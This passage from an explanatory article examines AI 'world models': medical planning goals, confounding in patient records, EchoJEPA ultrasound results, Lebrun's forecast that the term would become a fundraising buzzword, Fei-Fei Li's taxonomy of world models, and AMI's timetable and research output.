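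### Choosing the goal and learning from patient records

Even a perfect world model doesn't determine what the planner should aim for. The robots in the previous section's tests often received a picture of the finished task, but there is no such picture of a recovered patient. Someone has to choose measurements and decide how much each one counts. A planner told only to restore the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis could score well with a large dose of vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, even if it cut off blood to the fingers or the gut. Someone could add a penalty for that harm, but they would have to think of it first. A doctor can give an LLM a goal in ordinary words, which may convey more of what the doctor intends, but the LLM can misinterpret them.

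Medical world models must also learn the effects of treatments from records in which doctors chose the treatments. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* criticises systems that learn treatment decisions directly from records, because they inherit the habits of past doctors. Models that predict outcomes instead still face this difficulty, for example if doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients.

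| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild illness | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients die more often overall. A world model could learn the true effect if its representation captures severity. Otherwise, it would predict that withholding the drug saves lives, and a planner would act on that prediction. An LLM trained on the same records could make the same mistake, though its training data might also include the results of randomised trials, which avoid this error.

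*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with real records. In an audit of 945,707 patient-hours of intensive care, some parts of a treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, never appeared separately, so the data could not show what each did alone. Nabla's promised "what-if" analysis would have to estimate such individual effects.

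### Clinical tests so far

The best medical evidence for JEPA comes from heart ultrasound, where random speckle covers the image, like the flickering leaves in the cart example. In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 18 million ultrasound videos from about 300,000 patients. To test the method itself, they also trained two smaller networks of the same design on the same 525,000 videos with the same computing budget. One predicted representations and the other reconstructed pixels.

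| Training method | Average error in ejection fraction | Correct identification of the view |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting representations (JEPA) | 5.97 points | 85.5% |
| Reconstructing pixels | 8.15 points | 40.4% |

Ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The comparison supports AMI's argument about noisy data unusually well, because only the training method differs. The full-sized model also identified 79% of views after training on 1% of the labelled examples, while the best rival identified 42% after training on all of them. Groll and colleagues hope that world models will adapt more easily to medicine's many specialties, and this result gives that hope some support, though few specialties have 18 million videos to train on. EchoJEPA measures and classifies scans but doesn't take a treatment as input, so it can't compare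 two treatments.

Fan and colleagues describe a system that comes closer to planning. It uses features from V-JEPA 2.1 to guide an ultrasound probe to a particular view of the carotid artery in the neck. It reached the view in 86% of episodes replayed from recordings and in 83% of attempts on new volunteers. The volunteer test was prospective, but it involved finding a view, which an operator can try again, rather than treating disease. The 17% failure rate on volunteers is also far above the 1% that Lebrun rules out.

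Such tests are rare. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records up to July 2026 and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most work in the field uses past data, covers a single task or has not reached patients. An earlier review, *Beyond Generative AI* (2025), found that most systems only predict outcomes, whether or not they take a chosen action into account, and that few also plan.

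Delphi-2M, which Fan and colleagues also describe, is a large medical forecasting model built on token prediction. It learned from the disease histories of 400,000 people in Britain and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Forecasting how a patient's health will change therefore doesn't require a JEPA. However, models of this type usually represent treatments as just more events in the sequence, so they are poorly suited to comparing treatments. Lebrun's case is stronger for comparing treatments than for forecasting in general.

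Good medical knowledge doesn't guarantee good advice, either. In a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave participants descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the poor results were partly due to people leaving out important details, which a world model would need too.

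No published study has compared a JEPA-type model with a current LLM system on the same clinical decisions. Nabla's hope for regulatory approval has a precedent, though it involves neither technology. The FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials for testing automatic insulin control. According to Fan and colleagues, the agency accepted it for one narrow purpose, after extensive validation against clinical data.

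## The forecast that "world model" would become a fundraising buzzword

Investors backed AMI without waiting for clinical evidence. On 9 March 2026, as AMI announced its first big funding round, Lebrun told Anna Heim of TechCrunch that world models "will be the next buzzword" and that within six months every company would use the name to raise money. He said it with a smile, and he had just used the name to raise money himself. Nabla's notice of the round, which he co-signed, had the headline *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*.

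AMI raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* lists five lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Nvidia, Samsung and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, a site that tracks the company. AMI was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment and about $4.53 billion after it, so the new shares made up roughly 23% of the company (1.03 ÷ 4.53).

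The label may not have mattered much to these investors. Cathay described world models in its statement, but it also stressed that it had backed Lebrun at Nabla for years and recalled that their first conversation about AMI "wasn't a pitch". AMI could probably have raised a large sum under another label, because its chairman had won a Turing Award and its chief executive had already sold two companies.

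### How the forecast turned out

Lebrun predicted that more people would use the term "world model", that they would use it for different things, and that they would use it to attract investors. The six-month period he gave ended on 9 September.

The term had clearly spread by then. Fortune ran a feature on it in May, *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026). An Associated Press report published by ABC News in June, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), describes a growing number of entrepreneurs turning to world models and quotes LeCun as saying on a podcast that "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword". LeCun is Lebrun's chairman, so he is not an independent source. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs, who competes with them both, called the term "one of the most important and most overloaded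 terms in AI today".

Li explained what she meant in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). People apply the name to a video model that draws beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. So the second claim is true as well, but was already true in March. World Labs launched Marble as a "multimodal world model" in November 2025 and announced new funding on 18 February 2026, three weeks before Lebrun spoke, according to its list of posts, *Research & Insights*.

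The claim about investors is the hardest to check, because relabelling would show up most clearly in pitches to investors, which companies rarely publish. Decart, whose Oasis model is used for robotics and self-driving tests, reached a valuation of nearly $4 billion in May, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026). That shows investors would pay a lot for a company in this field, but not that the term "world model" persuaded them. Better evidence would be a company that adopted the label after March, kept doing the same work and then found it easier to raise money. World Labs isn't such a case, because it used the term earlier. Nor is Overworld, a small Rhode Island company building game worlds, which Louis Castricato founded in 2025 after deciding that fundamental research on LLMs was finished.

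Two much larger deals came after the deadline. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the chipmaker AMD agreed on 28 September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (McCallion, 2026) expected the purchase to close by the end of the year. In November Amazon bought Decart's technology and hired its founders for about $7.5 billion, according to *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026). The technology was Decart's optimisation software, which makes AI models run more efficiently on chips, so the price is weak evidence of what world models are worth. Both deals were also purchases by large companies, whereas Lebrun was talking about start-ups raising funds. "World model" was also not the only label in use, since Fortune described World Labs as a "physical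 AI startup".

The forecast is false if "every company" is taken literally. According to the Associated Press, investors were committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which built their businesses on language models. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that by September 2026 "world model" was a fashionable name for several technologies and some companies using it could command valuations in the billions. It is unknown whether the name itself brought in any of the money.

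### What carries the label

Li sorts the field with a diagram from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The world has a state *s*, meaning everything about it at one moment. An agent never sees the state itself, only an observation *o*, such as a camera image. It chooses an action *a*, and the state changes. Leaving out randomness, the loop consists of three functions:

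- s′ = T(s, a), which gives the next state
- o = O(s), which gives what the agent sees
- a = π(o, goal), which gives what the agent does

In Li's scheme, a renderer outputs observations, a simulator outputs states and a planner outputs actions. She calls all three world models. A JEPA doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It predicts a representation, which may leave out much of the state, and it becomes a planner only when a search procedure uses its predictions to choose actions.

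Li also counts VLAs, which Lebrun dismisses, as planners. If a VLA counts as a world model, Lebrun can no longer use the term to express his disagreement with the people who build VLAs. He asks whether a machine should predict the results of its actions before choosing one, and the products now on offer differ on this point.

| System | What it predicts | Does it take actions as input? | Is it used for planning? |
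|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA (AMI) | Representations of future states | Yes | Yes, in research |
| Marble (World Labs) | A 3D scene to match a text, image, video or sketch | No | Indirectly, as a place to train robots |
| Atlas (World Labs) | Unseen parts of a scene, as images, video or 3D | Camera movements | Indirectly, through simulations for robotics |
| Genie 4 (Google DeepMind) | The next sights and sounds of a scene | Yes, from the user | Not in its consumer release |
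| Overworld's game worlds | How a scene changes around a character | Yes, from the player | No, people play in them |

Marble produces a scene in two forms. One is a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, which looks realistic from any angle. The other is a collision mesh, a set of surfaces that a physics engine uses to determine where objects would touch. The physics engine, which is conventional software, rather than Marble, then predicts what happens when a robot pushes something.

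Atlas mostly predicts across space. Given one photograph of a garden, it can draw an aerial view of the property that gets the garden right but invents the rest. World Labs showed that adding a photograph of the cottage next door corrected the cottage in the image, and that adding a third, of the main house, made the whole scene accurate. Moving the camera is a very limited kind of action because it changes only what the viewer sees, not the garden itself.

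Genie 4 comes closer to what Lebrun means. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced it on 27 October as a simulation that responds in real time, has sound and more advanced physics, and is steered by Google's Gemini models (*Genie 4*, 2026). At first only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Three weeks later Google began offering it to subscribers on its most expensive AI plan, though it had not published full details of the technical improvements (gen-ai.news, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

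### The case for generative world models

AMI thinks producing pixels is the wrong way to model the world. That is a claim about which method works better, and a generative model can still be a world model. A system that generates the next frame from recent frames and a user's command is predicting the result of an action. If it does this well, it must have learned something about the scene that no single frame shows, for instance that a room is still there after the player turns away.

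A planner could use such a system as it uses a JEPA, by generating a short video for each candidate action and choosing the action whose video ends best. Li reports that several robotics laboratories have built on already trained video models, so that one network predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. She expects renderers, simulators and planners to merge, since knowing how a cup responds to a push helps with drawing it, simulating it and picking it up. Video also has the practical advantage that a person can see errors in it, such as a cup passing through the table, which they couldn't see in 192 unlabelled numbers.

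Looking right is a weak test, though. Li says that the buildings in a generated drone shot may seem flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them, and that renderers can't be trusted to design a building or train a robot. World Labs sells a simulator, so she has a commercial reason to rank simulators higher, but the problem she describes is real. In the Atlas example, the invented house could look as solid as the photographed garden. The heart-ultrasound comparison also favoured AMI's method over reconstructing pixels.

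AMI's models can be wrong too, and a test in simulation may not reveal the error. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a self-driving car that learns to drive too fast in the rain because wet roads in its simulated city are less slippery than real ones. The car then passes its safety test because the test uses the same simulation.

### AMI's timetable and output

In January 2026 Lebrun put AMI's first usable results "about one year" away. In March he said commercial use was years away. By July AMI had neither a product nor a date for one, and Performance Golf adds that the company was looking for partners in Asia to provide practical training environments. These statements can all be true, since a model might work for one partner long before AMI can sell it widely. The year Lebrun estimated doesn't end until January 2027. But after the money arrived, he no longer gave a date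 that outsiders could check.

AMI also promised open papers and code. The French Tech Journal found that most papers from AMI staff before October still had ties to earlier employers such as Meta. It singles out H-JEPA as clearly tied to AMI. H-JEPA was released with its code on 5 October, almost seven months after AMI's launch. Its lead author, Wancong Zhang, a New York University doctoral student whom LeCun advises, joined AMI as a research intern in May.

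Other work is harder to credit to the company. Randall Balestriero, a professor at Brown University, appears as an AMI researcher on several papers but had not announced a job there when the French Tech Journal updated its site on 12 October. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to propose actions as well as predict their results, which puts something like Garrido's combination of a VLA and a world model in a single network. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned about 32 times faster and raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact. On long tasks, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

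AMI has therefore begun to keep its promise on research, though it says much less about products. ClawBeat, in its summary of a September panel discussion, called the silence of world model companies a deliberate way to avoid attracting rivals. Even Alex de Vigan, whose company Physicl supplies them with data, knew little about what they would use it for. A company can publish its methods and hide its business plan without contradicting itself. But while outsiders can check how H-JEPA steers a simulated robot through a maze, they can't check whether AMI has anything that a factory would buy.

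AMI's own researchers are also using the label more broadly. Balestriero's *Towards Financial World Modeling* applies the JEPA approach to market prices. The French Tech Journal takes this as a sign that AMI wants one framework for robotics, driving and finance. Prices are noisy and continuous, which fits Lebrun's argument, but they are very different from the hospitals, factories and robots he usually talks about.

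### Would "world model" pass Lebrun's own test?

In his July interview with TechCrunch, Lebrun rejected the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI" because he thought neither had a useful definition. Google, by contrast, calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*. The article argues that making convincing fake worlds doesn't amount to understanding the real one.

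A useful definition should at least let people who disagree about a technology classify systems the same way, and the industry's use of "world model" does not. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complained that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, August 2026). She added that researchers don't know what such a model should contain, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence they hope for.

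Lebrun and LeCun's narrower meaning of "world model" is easier to define than "AGI". Anyone can check whether a system takes an action as input and predicts what follows. "AGI" refers to a level of ability across many tasks, and people disagree about both the level and the tasks.

But the narrow definition doesn't always favour AMI's technology. Genie 4 meets the requirement about actions, while EchoJEPA, the heart-ultrasound model, doesn't, even though it uses LeCun's design. The definition also sets no standard of accuracy, so the one-line model in the earlier planning example would count even where its predictions were wrong. A hospital or factory would also need to know which outcomes the model predicts, how far ahead, and how often it is wrong.
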